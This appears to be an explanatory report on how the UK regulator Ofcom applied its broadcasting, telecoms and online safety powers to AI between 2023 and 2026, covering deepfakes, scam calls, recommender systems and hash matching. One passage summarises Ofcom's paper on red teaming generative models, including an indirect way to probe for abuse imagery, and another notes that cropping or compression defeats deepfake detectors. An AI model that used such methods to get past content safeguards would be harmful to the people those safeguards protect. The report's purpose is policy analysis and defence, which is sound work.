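# How Ofcom has applied its existing powers to AI, 2023 to 2026

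## Ofcom's existing powers and the government's request to regulators, 2023 to early 2024

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, is the UK's communications regulator. It covers fixed and mobile telecoms, post, the radio spectrum, television and radio broadcasting, on-demand and video-sharing services established in the UK and, since late 2023, online safety. It also has duties on media literacy, telecoms security and the plurality of news media. A regulator that covers several communications sectors, as Ofcom does, is called a converged regulator.

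Most of these sectors use AI. Ofcom (2024) noted in its first AI strategy that search engines and social media already rely on it, and that network operators use it to plan networks and detect fraud. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, can also make deepfake pornography or mimic a relative's voice on the phone. In March 2023 the government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, using the powers they already had, rather than pass a general AI law. Ofcom has since published three yearly AI strategies, for 2024/25, 2025/26 and 2026/27. How much it could do under them depended partly on what ministers had asked for, but more on what Parliament had already put into law.

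### The White Paper and its five principles

The policy dates from the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) that Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The government wanted regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop carries little risk, but a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis carries a lot, so a single rule for chatbots would not suit both. For the same reason, the government declined to write a strict legal definition of AI. It described AI by two traits: adaptivity (the system learns patterns that its makers may not have foreseen) and autonomy (it can act without a person's continuing control).

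Five principles were to hold the approach together across sectors:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how it reaches its decisions.
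- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for the system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, have a way to challenge it.

None of the principles had the force of law. The government chose not to legislate mainly because "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It also wanted regulators to fit the principles to sectors they knew well, and it wanted more evidence before legislating. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles once parliamentary time allowed, but they would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.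 Under the duty, a regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but it could still have concluded that its sector needed no action.

The principles therefore gave regulators such as Ofcom a way to consider their existing work, but no new powers. The government wrote that it did not anticipate extending any regulator's remit. The fifth principle, contestability and redress, shows the effect most clearly. The White Paper created no new rights or routes to redress, so a person harmed by an AI system could contest the outcome only where existing law allowed it.

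The UK Government also ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing expert bodies. Instead, it proposed a set of central functions inside government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments, advise businesses and the public, and keep UK practice compatible with rules abroad. They would also support "sandboxes", schemes in which firms develop new products with help from regulators.

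### The February 2024 response and the letter to Ofcom

The UK Government published its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), on 6 February 2024. The response, which shares the White Paper's title, reported 409 written replies. Nearly all respondents agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles. However, most supported a statutory duty on regulators, and around a third of those who answered on that point wanted further targeted legislation, with many suggesting wider powers for regulators. Most also thought that existing routes to redress for AI harms were inadequate.

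Ministers kept the principles non-statutory all the same, and put the duty off until they had seen how regulators got on. The practical help was more definite than it had been a year earlier:

- £10 million for regulators to build AI skills and tools
- a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to assess risks across sectors
- initial guidance on applying the principles
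- a steering committee of government and regulators, due by spring 2024
- a review, with regulators, of gaps in their powers and remits
- a pilot advice service for innovators, run by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom works with the competition, data protection and financial regulators.

The government's fund was modest, and an even split among the fourteen bodies that ministers asked for AI plans would have given each a little over £700,000. The government meant the money mainly for regulators with less AI expertise, so it probably changed little at Ofcom.

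*Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications* (Donelan, 2024), sent a few days earlier, on 1 February, asked Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, for an update on Ofcom's strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. An annex suggested covering the laws that give Ofcom its powers and how they bear on AI, concrete steps taken on the five principles, any guidance to industry, the risks in its sectors, overlaps with other regulators, and plans for the next twelve months. It also invited Ofcom to say how many people worked on AI, what budget they had, and which skills were missing.

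These were requests, and Donelan wrote that Ofcom, as an independent regulator, was best placed to decide the form and substance of its reply. The UK Government planned to use regulators' accounts of their own readiness when deciding whether they needed a statutory duty after all. Ofcom published its reply on 26 March, five weeks before the deadline.

### Broadcasting, telecoms and competition powers

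The oldest of the main statutes is the Communications Act 2003. Its broadcasting provisions require Ofcom to set standards for television and radio programmes, which Ofcom does in its Broadcasting Code. The standards protect under-18s, require accurate and impartial news, and guard audiences against harmful or offensive material. They apply to whatever a broadcaster transmits, so a misleading news clip breaks the rules whether an editor cut it together or an AI model generated it. Rules like these are called technology-neutral because they address outcomes for people, regardless of the technology behind them. This is the main reason a law from 2003 can apply to AI.

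The same Act lets Ofcom set "general conditions", rules that telecoms providers must follow to operate in the UK. Under them, Ofcom can instruct a provider to block access to numbers or services on grounds of fraud or misuse. If criminals use a cloned voice to trick someone out of money, Ofcom can have the phone number blocked, as it can in any other phone scam. The general conditions do not apply to the company that made the voice-cloning tool unless it is also a telecoms provider.

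The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify, reduce and prepare for security risks, and Ofcom oversees their compliance. Attackers can use AI to write malicious software or find weak points in a network, and providers can use it to spot abnormal activity early. A provider that puts a poorly tested AI system into its network also creates a risk that the Act covers.

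Ofcom also shares competition and consumer powers in the communications sectors with the Competition and Markets Authority. The obvious application to AI is personalised pricing, where a company uses customer data to charge people different amounts for the same service. Ofcom wrote only that it "may have powers to investigate such matters".

### How the Online Safety Act works

The Online Safety Act is the law most likely to matter for generative AI, but Ofcom's powers under it were new. It became law on 26 October 2023, seven months after the White Paper. When Donelan wrote to Ofcom the following February to ask how it would fit AI into this regime, Ofcom had published only draft Codes of Practice on illegal content, and the safety duties tied to them had not yet taken effect.

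The Act applies to three kinds of service. A user-to-user service, such as a social network or video-sharing site, lets people encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. A search service lets people search websites or databases. The third kind publishes its own pornographic content, and its main duty is to keep children out by checking ages. Any other service has no duties under the Act, however risky it is. This limit became important in 2026, when regulators had to deal with chatbots.

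Providers of user-to-user and search services must begin with a risk assessment of how likely their users are to encounter illegal content and how much harm it could cause. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must do the same for legal content that is harmful to them. The assessment must cover the service's design, including AI-driven features such as recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next.

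The provider must then take proportionate measures against the risks it has found, so a large platform with serious risks is expected to do more than a small forum with few. For "priority" illegal content, the most serious category, the measures must include ones to prevent people from encountering it. Child sexual abuse material belongs to this category, and Ofcom took the view that AI-generated material could as well.

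The wording of the duties leaves room for argument, so Ofcom issues Codes of Practice, which list recommended measures. The law treats a provider that adopts the measures in a Code as complying with the matching duty. A provider may choose other measures, but it must be able to show that they fulfil the duty. The Codes let Ofcom respond to new technology without a new Act. For instance, it could recommend automated content moderation, in which AI scans text, images and video for harmful material. However, the Codes cannot extend the Act to services it doesn't cover.

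If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can demand information from the provider and open an investigation. If it finds reasonable grounds to think the provider has failed in a duty, it issues a provisional notice, and the provider can respond. Ofcom then makes its final decision, and can order the provider to remedy the failure, fine it, or do both. In serious cases, it can ask a court to make other companies, such as payment firms or internet access providers, withdraw their services from the site.

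The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. With *R* for that revenue:

maximum fine = the greater of £18 million and 0.10 × *R*

The maximum fine is £18 million when *R* is £180 million or less, and 10% of *R* when it is more. A company with revenue of £50 million can therefore be fined up to £18 million, or 36% of its revenue, and one with revenue of £2 billion can be fined up to £200 million. The fine in any given case has to be proportionate to the breach.

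### The objection that sector regulation leaves gaps

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, detailed a weakness in the plan in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Large parts of the economy, including recruitment, policing, retail and much of central government, have no regulator of their own or only a patchwork of regulators, so it was unclear who would apply the five principles there.

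The institute had asked the law firm AWO to test this on three hypothetical cases: an AI system that manages workers' shifts, one that analyses biometric data for a mortgage application, and a chatbot that advises benefits claimants. AWO judged that a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm to the workers and very unlikely to prevent the harm to the benefits claimants. The mortgage applicant's prospects were better, because the financial regulator concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. Three hypothetical cases are thin evidence about a whole economy, and none fell within Ofcom's remit. If anything, they suggest that this part of the objection applies less to Ofcom, which is much more like the financial regulator than the thinly spread data protection and equality regulators.

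The institute also feared that regulators might neglect the principles where they conflicted with statutory duties. This was less of a concern at Ofcom, which considered the principles "broadly aligned with the underlying principles of our regulatory regimes".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about where regulators can intervene applies more directly to Ofcom. Many regulators focus on outcomes, so they deal with a technology only when it is sold or used. The large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots are further up the supply chain, and the Institute warned that regulators might struggle to reach the companies best able to fix a problem. It recommended a statutory duty backed by reporting to Parliament, and asked the government to explore a common set of powers for regulators, including powers over developers before their products reach the market. A witness also told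 a UK parliamentary committee that large language models could strain technology-neutral rules, because regulators may lack the understanding and transparency they need to apply them.

The UK Government had already accepted in the White Paper that some AI risks fall between regulators' remits, and that large language models were unlikely to come directly under any single regulator. A year later it conceded that many existing legal frameworks might not deal effectively with the most capable general-purpose systems, and said it expected every country to need legislation eventually. It disagreed with its critics about timing, arguing that acting before anyone properly understood the risks could itself do harm. In the meantime, officials would look for gaps and Parliament could close them with targeted changes to the law.

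Fixing gaps in the law as they appear is reasonable if someone spots them early and Parliament acts quickly. Otherwise people go unprotected until the law changes. The White Paper included a box of hypothetical harms that existing laws might fail to address. The first was deepfake pornography made with generative AI.

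## The 2024/25 strategy: AI risks under existing broadcasting, telecoms and online safety rules

Ofcom published its response to Donelan's request on 26 March 2024. The sixteen-page document contains no new rules for companies. Ofcom wrote that it would "focus on the services that people use rather than the underlying technologies", and most of the document follows from that choice. Ofcom had little legal alternative because, as it had told a House of Lords committee the previous September, it had no single power to regulate AI, or any other technology, across its sectors (Ofcom, 2023).

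The rules that apply to an AI tool depend on where its output ends up. If a television producer uses a voice-cloning program to narrate a documentary, the Broadcasting Code applies. If a criminal uses it on the phone, Ofcom can act through the telecoms providers. If someone posts a cloned clip on social media, the platform has duties under the Online Safety Act. The company that built the program usually has no duties under any of these rules.

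### Three risks that cut across sectors

Ofcom grouped AI risks by how they affect people, because a fake video or voice can do similar harm whether it arrives by television, phone or social media. As a converged regulator, it could then study the problem once for all its sectors. It named three risks:

- Synthetic media, meaning video, images, text or voice that AI has generated wholly or partly. People can use it to depict child sexual abuse, terrorism or non-consensual pornography, and to make disinformation and fraud more convincing.
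- Personalisation, where AI decides what each person sees or pays. A recommender system could spread illegal content further or make UK news harder to find, and companies could personalise prices.
- Security and resilience. Besides helping attackers, AI could cause an outage if badly written code uses too much energy or bandwidth.

The grouping suits synthetic media best, since Ofcom could point to work on it in all three sectors. Personalisation covers problems that share little besides the technique, and Ofcom's powers over them differ a lot. Platforms were about to have legal duties over illegal content that their recommender systems promote. On news, Ofcom was still working towards possible recommendations to the government. On pricing, it listed only a discussion paper from August 2020.

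### Broadcasting: a deepfake in the news

Ofcom had applied its broadcasting rules to AI a year before the strategy. Ofcom's *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, a two-page note to the broadcasters it licenses, came out on 3 April 2023, five days after the White Paper. A deepfake, in the sense Ofcom used there, puts a person's likeness into an existing image or video with realistic results. Ofcom was confident that the Broadcasting Code already protected audiences, and pointed to four parts of it:

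- Section Two protects audiences from harm and offence, and from material that seriously misleads them.
- Section Five requires news to be duly accurate and impartial, where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme.
- Section Seven covers unjust or unfair treatment of people and organisations.
- Section Eight covers unwarranted invasions of privacy, including while a broadcaster is gathering material.

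In the note, Ofcom advised broadcasters to consider whether their checks needed to change, and reminded them that they remained responsible for what they transmitted. The note didn't ban any use of synthetic media or require broadcasters to label it.

Suppose a news programme shows a social media clip of a minister announcing a new tax, without realising that the clip is a deepfake. The report's central fact is false, so it very likely breaks Rule 5.1, on due accuracy. Under Rule 5.2, the broadcaster should normally correct a significant mistake on air, and quickly. The minister could also complain of unfair treatment under Section Seven. There would probably be no breach if the programme had used the clip in a report about deepfakes and told viewers that it was fake.

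A case that did not involve AI shows how strictly Ofcom reads these rules. Ofcom's *Good Morning Britain* (2024) concerned an ITV news bulletin of 13 September 2023 about floods in Libya. For fifteen seconds, the bulletin showed footage of a 2021 mudslide in Atami, Japan, under a caption about the Libyan dead. A day-shift reporter had taken the footage from social media without finishing the checks, and a night-shift colleague assumed they were complete.

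ITV argued that the rest of the report was accurate and that viewers had still understood the story. It also thought most viewers would have stopped watching before a correction could run. Ofcom found that ITV had breached both rules. It considered the footage central to the report and held ITV responsible for accuracy despite the pressures of a busy newsroom.

None of this reasoning depends on how the footage came to be wrong, so a deepfake would very likely lead to the same decision. However, a deepfake would be harder to catch. After the mistake, ITV added reverse image searches to its checks. These can trace recycled footage to its source, but a newly generated video may have no earlier source.

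Ofcom's decision also came eight months after the broadcast, which would be far too late in an election. In *Election programming* (2024), a note issued before the local elections that May, Ofcom promised to deal quickly with cases about synthetic footage and warned that a breach could lead to a statutory sanction. Ofcom's *Election Note to Broadcasters 2024* (2024) pointed broadcasters back to this guidance before the general election.

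### Telecoms: scam calls and suppliers' software

Ofcom's power to have phone numbers blocked comes from General Condition B4.4, as Ofcom (2023) explained to a committee of MPs. The power covers any misuse, so Ofcom does not have to show that the caller's voice was synthetic.

Blocking numbers is a limited remedy, though, because someone has to notice the scam first and the caller can move to another number. Criminals also "spoof" numbers, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen, so blocking that number may not stop the real caller. In April 2023 Ofcom consulted on a way for networks to check that a caller's number was genuine.

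AI makes it cheap for scammers to produce personalised messages and cloned voices, but it also helps providers block scams. Ofcom gave the example of the mobile operator EE, whose AI system was stopping up to a million international scam calls a day. In the strategy, Ofcom proposed no change to the general conditions and planned to monitor AI-related scams through its contact with the industry.

The security duties cover AI-assisted attacks and also affect the AI that providers use in defence. If a provider relies on machine learning to spot unusual activity on its network, Ofcom has an interest in whether the system works. Ofcom told MPs that it could demand information, carry out inspections and take enforcement action if it suspected that the system did not work.

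Telecoms providers buy software from suppliers that may use generative AI to write it, and Ofcom warned that such code can copy faults from existing examples into many systems at once. The legal duty described in the strategy falls on the provider, so Ofcom deals with suppliers' use of AI only indirectly, by asking providers how they manage the risk. For 2024/25, Ofcom planned to gather intelligence on AI risks among suppliers, investigate the security incidents that providers reported, and check whether AI had played a part in them.

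### Online safety: content, feeds and moderation tools

The Online Safety Act treats AI-generated content like any other content. If someone makes an illegal image with an AI tool and posts it on a user-to-user service, the platform has to reduce the chance that other people will encounter it. On the day the Act became law, Ofcom (2023) wrote that it would judge companies on their systems and processes, and that the presence of illegal content would not by itself prove a breach.

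Those systems include recommender systems, which services must cover in their risk assessments. In its draft Codes of November 2023, Ofcom also proposed that certain services collect safety data whenever they test a change to a recommender system. A video platform testing a new feed on some users would have to check whether those users saw more illegal content, as well as whether they watched for longer.

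The strategy also raised the possibility of recommending AI moderation tools in the Codes. The Act limits Ofcom's power to do this for "proactive technology", which covers tools that identify content, detect patterns of behaviour or profile users. Ofcom told MPs that it could require such tools only for certain duties, and that in some cases it first had to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias they were. Such tools can be inaccurate. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) cited the regulator's own study of hate speech detectors, in which one popular tool misclassified 87% of the hate speech in a test set.

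### How closely the five principles match

Ofcom gave the Online Safety Act as an example of a law already based on ideas similar to the government's five AI principles. It compared the principles with the four outcomes it wanted from online safety regulation: stronger safety governance, services designed with safety in mind, choice for users, and transparency. Only one of the five principles closely matches these outcomes, and the rest match loosely.

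| AI principle | Ofcom's online safety counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and governance | Stronger safety governance in companies | Close: both need someone to answer for managing risk |
| Safety, security and robustness | Services designed and operated with safety in mind | Partial: it protects users from harm, but covers less of whether an AI system is reliable or secure |
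| Transparency and explainability | Openness about safety measures and decisions | Partial: it covers a company's processes more than how an AI system reached a result |
| Fairness | Users' control over what they see and whom they interact with | Weak |
| Contestability and redress | Easy ways to report harmful content | Weak |

Fairness in the White Paper is about legal rights, discrimination and unfair markets. Even when people have full control over their feeds, an AI moderation tool can wrongly remove posts in their dialect more often than posts in other dialects. Ofcom already wanted companies to check their automated moderation tools for bias, which would have been a better counterpart to the White Paper's idea of fairness than control over feeds.

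The comparison for contestability has a similar problem, because reporting another user's post is different from challenging an AI system's decision about you. The Act does require something closer: services must let users complain if they think the service has wrongly removed their posts or blocked their account. That would include a removal by an AI tool. But the complaint goes to the company, and Ofcom had said it would not investigate individual cases.

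Ofcom did not make the same comparison for broadcasting or telecoms, although it noted where particular projects related to the principles. It encouraged companies to adopt the principles "where possible", so they remained voluntary for industry, as they had been under the White Paper.

### What bound companies, and what the strategy left open

An annex to the strategy lists 21 pieces of AI work for 2024/25, and only four bear directly on companies' legal obligations:

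- consulting on measures for the online safety Codes
- consulting on guidance about Ofcom's powers to demand information, including about algorithms
- issuing guidance to broadcasters on their responsibilities for AI, if needed
- investigating reports of telecoms security incidents.

Of these, only the investigations would use a power to enforce existing duties straight away. The other 17 items were research, monitoring, discussions with industry and government, and training for Ofcom's own staff. They included studies of how to detect synthetic media and how to keep children from AI-generated pornography, and work on whether AI might speed up the decline in broadcast viewing. Most of what Ofcom planned to do about AI that year would therefore not require a company to change anything, though Ofcom said that the list gave only examples and that other projects would also consider AI. Starting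 with research made sense in online safety, where the Codes were still in draft.

Ofcom also promised to "analyse and review potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits" and to work with the government on them. The document does not name any gaps. Ofcom had been a little more open six months earlier, when it told the Lords committee that it was trying to learn which generative AI services might fall outside the online safety law's definitions. It had also told MPs that some of the most pressing concerns about AI needed responses beyond regulators' existing remits, possibly including new legislation.

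Ofcom may have wanted to see the new regime working before it asked for more powers. But ministers were relying partly on regulators' accounts to decide whether the law needed to change, and Ofcom's gave them very little useful information. Deepfake pornography was the White Paper's first example of a harm that existing law might miss. The strategy mentions it as a risk but doesn't consider whether Ofcom could act against the companies whose tools produce it.

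### The research papers and the first Codes

On 23 July 2024, Ofcom published two discussion papers, neither of which placed any obligation on companies. For one of them, *Deepfake Defences* (2024), it had polled the public in June. In that poll, 43% of people aged 16 and over thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, as did half of children aged 8 to 15. These figures are self-reported, and only 9% of those aged 16 and over felt confident that they could recognise a deepfake.

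Ofcom set out four ways to limit the harm from deepfakes. Developers can stop a model from producing certain content, or attach information such as a watermark to its output. Platforms can try to detect deepfakes and can enforce rules against them. All four have weaknesses. For example, cropping a video or lowering its resolution can defeat a detection tool, and one expert told Ofcom that forensic techniques need replacing after only two to five years.

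Ofcom was also more open in the paper than in the strategy about the limits of the law. It acknowledged that the Act mostly applies to services that deal with users and leaves out the companies that develop and host AI models. It said it would be "challenging to make inroads" without action at that earlier stage. Ofcom could only urge those companies to test their models and delay releasing unsafe ones. It said it would keep working with the government to identify gaps in the rules on deepfakes and generative AI.

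The other paper was about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful content so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. A team sets its objectives, attacks the model with prompts, analyses the results and acts on them. Ofcom estimated that one exercise, on eating disorder content, would take twelve people a combined 143 working days, though a small company could run a much simpler version.

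A company can't use red teaming to test directly whether its model will produce child sexual abuse material, the harm that worried Ofcom most, because making or possessing such material is a crime in the UK. One workaround is to test separately whether the model can generate pornography and whether it can depict children. Ofcom thought it might later recommend red teaming in a Code, but wanted to know more about the costs and the effects on privacy and free expression.

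In November 2024, Ofcom published an open letter explaining how the Online Safety Act applies to generative AI and chatbots. It published the final illegal harms Codes in December, and the related duties took effect in March 2025. The children's Codes followed in April, with their duties due to start in July.

For AI, the most important measures concern recommender systems and moderation. The illegal harms Codes kept the proposal on safety data from tests of recommender systems. Under the children's Codes, services whose feeds pose a risk should keep children from seeing the most harmful material, such as pornography and content that promotes suicide. These measures carry legal weight, unlike most of the work in the strategy's annex.

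The illegal harms Codes also recommend that certain services use "hash matching" to find child sexual abuse material. A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image, which a platform can compare with a database of known illegal images. The technique works well for images that are shared repeatedly, but much less well for newly generated ones, whose hashes are not yet in any database.

Neither set of Codes recommended red teaming or watermarking. Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) announced another discussion paper on watermarks, AI labels and similar tools that July. In its priorities for online safety, the UK government had said it aimed to get as much as possible out of "the Act's existing provisions", but would consider new legislation where a problem clearly needed it.

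## The 2025/26 strategy: support for AI use, and what came of the plans

Ofcom published its second AI strategy on 6 June 2025, in response to a different request from government. Donelan's letter had been mostly about principles, risks and skills. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, asked regulators how their work supported AI innovation. Ofcom (2025) wrote that the strategy "focuses mainly on the opportunities provided by AI". Ten of its thirty pages cover what AI can do for industry and how Ofcom can help, and five cover risks.

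The opportunities include live captions and automatic dubbing on television, software that predicts faults in a phone network, and systems that read handwritten addresses for postal companies. Most were already technically possible. Ofcom classed only better management of the radio spectrum and better routes for deliveries as entirely in the future.

### What changed from the first strategy

Ofcom's 2025/26 strategy did not mention the government's five AI principles, although Ofcom had promised in 2024 to keep using them to assess AI risks. The strategy referred instead to Ofcom's own Regulatory Principles, which guide how it regulates in every sector. A few of the government's ideas still appeared in individual projects, such as a plan to monitor whether telecoms companies were making their AI systems explainable. But the strategy did not make clear whether Ofcom still checked AI risks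 against fairness or contestability. Ministers had never introduced the "due regard" duty, so Ofcom did not have to explain the change.

One of Ofcom's Regulatory Principles is a "bias against intervention", with a willingness to act promptly where necessary. Ofcom also stressed that companies could use AI "without first checking with us for permission". This changed the emphasis more than the law, since technology-neutral rules don't single out AI for approval.

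Companies still have duties once they deploy a system. A social network can add an AI chatbot without Ofcom's approval, but if this changes the service significantly, the Online Safety Act requires the company to carry out a new risk assessment itself. If the assessment is poor, Ofcom may not find out until the chatbot has harmed someone.

Ofcom promised to remove rules where necessary, but did not identify any that were holding AI back. A year later, Ofcom (2026) was still asking network operators whether its security requirements discouraged them from using AI.

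Ofcom kept the three risks from its first strategy, but its discussions with outside organisations suggested that industry would benefit directly from AI while the risks would "primarily flow to the consumer". If that is right, companies have less reason to reduce the risks on their own, which is an argument for intervention. Ofcom said it would support industry while making sure that consumers shared in the benefits and that the risks were dealt with.

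The strategy's evidence was mostly about deepfakes and other synthetic media. Only 34% of adults said they were confident recognising AI-generated content online. An Internet Matters study had found that 10% of children aged 13 to 16 had appeared in fake nude images or videos, or knew someone who had. Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

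Another figure in the strategy is wrong. It states that "1 in 5 (14%)" of UK internet users aged 16 and over had seen a sexual deepfake. But 14% is about one in seven, and a summary page Ofcom (2025) published the same day gave it as a share of the two in five who said they had seen any deepfake. Advanced Television's *Research* (2024) had reported the result the same way in July 2024. The share of all users was therefore about 6% (0.43 × 0.14). Among people who had seen a sexual deepfake, 15% said it showed someone they knew and 6% said it showed themselves.

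### Test labs, data and advice

Ofcom grouped its support for AI into four kinds. The first was technical research, including places where companies can try out new technology. Ofcom and Digital Catapult, an innovation organisation, run SONIC Labs, where makers of mobile network equipment can test whether their products work together. The labs were also studying how networks could use AI.

The second kind was data. Ofcom publishes measurements of mobile signal strength and radio spectrum use, which researchers and companies can train AI models on. Such UK data is scarce, so the offer is useful, but Ofcom gave no example of a model trained on it.

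Third, Ofcom worked with other institutions so that companies would not face conflicting rules. In March 2025, Ofcom and the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) held an event on responsible generative AI for 200 experts and decision-makers, where they explained their shared policy positions.

The fourth kind was direct advice to companies, and the main example was the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub. A new AI product may raise questions for several regulators. For example, an app that uses customers' messages to recommend phone contracts could raise questions about data protection, consumer law and telecoms rules. The Hub let a company put such questions to all four DRCF regulators through one contact point and get free, informal advice. The DRCF also planned an archive of case studies so that other companies could learn from the answers. The DRCF ran the Hub as a pilot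 during 2024/25, and by June 2025 Ofcom and its partners were evaluating it and planning a successor.

### Staff and internal trials

Both strategies list more than 100 technology experts at Ofcom, about 60 of whom specialise in AI. Some had built AI tools, including one that estimates a person's age from images and another that adds invisible watermarks to pictures. Ofcom also brought in academics, including one who joined for a year in February 2025 to study AI, media literacy and trust in news.

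Ofcom clearly had people who understood AI, which partly answers critics of regulators' capacity, such as the parliamentary witness who doubted regulators' understanding of large language models. It is harder to tell whether Ofcom had enough of these people. The number of AI experts stayed at about 60 between March 2024 and June 2025, although the first online safety duties took effect in that period, and Ofcom did not say how many worked on enforcement. Hiring more experts would not address the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection, which was about powers over AI developers.

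Ofcom was also running more than a dozen trials of AI in its own work. In one, staff used AI to translate Ofcom's recordings of broadcasts when dealing with complaints about programmes in other languages. This freed the equivalent of seven full-time posts for other work and reduced translation costs. Ofcom did not report how accurate the translations were, which matters because a mistranslated phrase could affect whether a broadcaster appears to have broken the rules.

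Ofcom gave no comparable savings for its other trials, which may have been less advanced. Its staff had built a tool to find common themes in consultation responses, and then began looking at similar commercial products. They also used AI to plan how licence holders could share spectrum, and to test, document and sometimes write software. Ofcom expected to keep most tools on trial until it was confident they were safe and secure.

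### What Ofcom delivered

The annex to the 2025/26 strategy lists 33 pieces of planned AI work, compared with 21 the year before. Many are open-ended promises to monitor or engage, which nobody can easily check. Seven of the more specific plans had the following results by early December 2026:

| Plan in June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Propose hash matching for intimate images | Consultation in June 2025, final decision on 18 May 2026, in force from 30 September 2026 |
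| Test watermarking tools | Findings published on 11 July 2025 |
| Publish final guidance on women's and girls' safety | Published in November 2025, with a progress report due in summer 2027 |
| Explore measures against deepfake scam adverts | Draft Codes on 10 July 2026, final decision due by mid-2027 |
| Develop a successor to the AI and Digital Hub | DRCF hub on agentic AI, with findings published in March 2026 |
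| Study AI in mobile networks and use the results in guidance | Research still in progress in June 2026 |
| Issue AI guidance to broadcasters "as necessary" | Research on broadcasters' use of AI, but no new guidance listed by June 2026 |

Ofcom did best in online safety, where it had new powers and a set procedure for turning proposals into Code measures, but not every result there put an obligation on companies. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) covered four ways to tell people where content came from: watermarks, metadata about a file's origin, AI labels, and notes that add context. Ofcom's experiment showed that people could remove common watermarks from images to varying extents. According to MLex's *Deepfake detection needs mix of measures, platforms told in UK watchdog report* (2025), Ofcom concluded that no single tool was enough and warned against leaving users to detect deepfakes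 themselves. The Online Safety Act did not require companies to use any of these four methods.

The guidance on women's and girls' safety also has less force than a Code. In the draft, Ofcom recommended red teaming to stop people misusing AI tools to make intimate deepfakes. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) asked for evidence on whether services had improved since the guidance came out. It said it would consider recommending changes to the Act if they had not done enough.

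Ofcom's work on deepfake scam adverts shows how long it can take to turn research into binding rules. Ofcom used its deepfake research to draft new Codes for the largest services, which it proposed in its *Consultation* (2026). PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code as UK loses 200m a year* (2026) reports nearly 40 draft measures, all about paid-for advertising. The draft Codes also include a testing measure for search services that offer advertisers a tool for generating adverts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on proposed Fraudulent Advertising Code of Practice*. If Ofcom takes until mid-2027 to finish the Codes, about three years will have passed since its first deepfake paper.

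The DRCF replaced the Hub with a new one, which brought regulators, companies and researchers together to discuss agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human input. These discussions may help regulators prepare, but they are no substitute for answering a company's questions about its own product. Ofcom separately spoke to more than 60 entrepreneurs, small companies and others about their problems with regulation. In June 2026, it and the other DRCF members were still considering how to support them.

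Ofcom became less definite about guidance for mobile networks. In 2025 it said it would use the SONIC Labs study to develop guidance on network resilience, but in 2026 it said only that its research "may lead to" expectations in future guidance. Ofcom also listed guidance for broadcasters as a possibility in its first two strategies, then left it out of its 2026/27 plans. This omission mattered less, because broadcasters already had Ofcom's 2023 note.

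### Hash matching and newly generated images

The measure on intimate images put the most direct new obligation on companies. Ofcom had planned to decide on it with its other 2025 proposals, but brought the decision forward to May 2026 because of the urgent need to protect women and girls. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. The database they use should be at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading one. Services may use an equally effective alternative.

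The technique relies on "perceptual" hashes, which are codes calculated from what an image looks like. A copy that someone has resized or compressed gets nearly the same code as the original. In many systems the code is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and the software counts the positions at which two codes differ. With *d* for that number and *t* for a limit chosen in advance:

the images match if *d* ≤ *t*

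Suppose the codes are 256 bits long and two images match if their codes differ in no more than 30 bits. A compressed copy whose code differs from the original's in 10 bits would match. An unrelated photograph's code would typically differ in about half the bits, or 128, so it would not match. Raising the limit catches copies that have been edited more heavily but also produces more false matches. The service still has to judge whether a matched image is illegal.

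StopNCII.org lets people create a hash of an image on their own phone or computer, so the image never leaves the device. Participating platforms can then use the hash to block copies of the image, including when it is AI-generated.

Hash matching still misses newly generated images. If someone uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a colleague and posts it, the platform has no hash to compare it with. Platforms can block further copies only after the colleague learns that the image exists and gets its hash into the database. Even then, the person who made the image can generate another with a different pose and background, and its hash will probably not match.

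*EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, which explained the change to Parliament, said the aim was to prevent repeated uploads of "known" images, so that victims would not have to keep reporting them. Identity Week's *Tech platforms told to use detection technology* reported that the domestic abuse charity Refuge welcomed the measure. But critics objected in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* that victims still had to search for images of themselves. Both reactions are reasonable, because hash matching spares victims much of the repeated reporting, but they must still find the image the first time.

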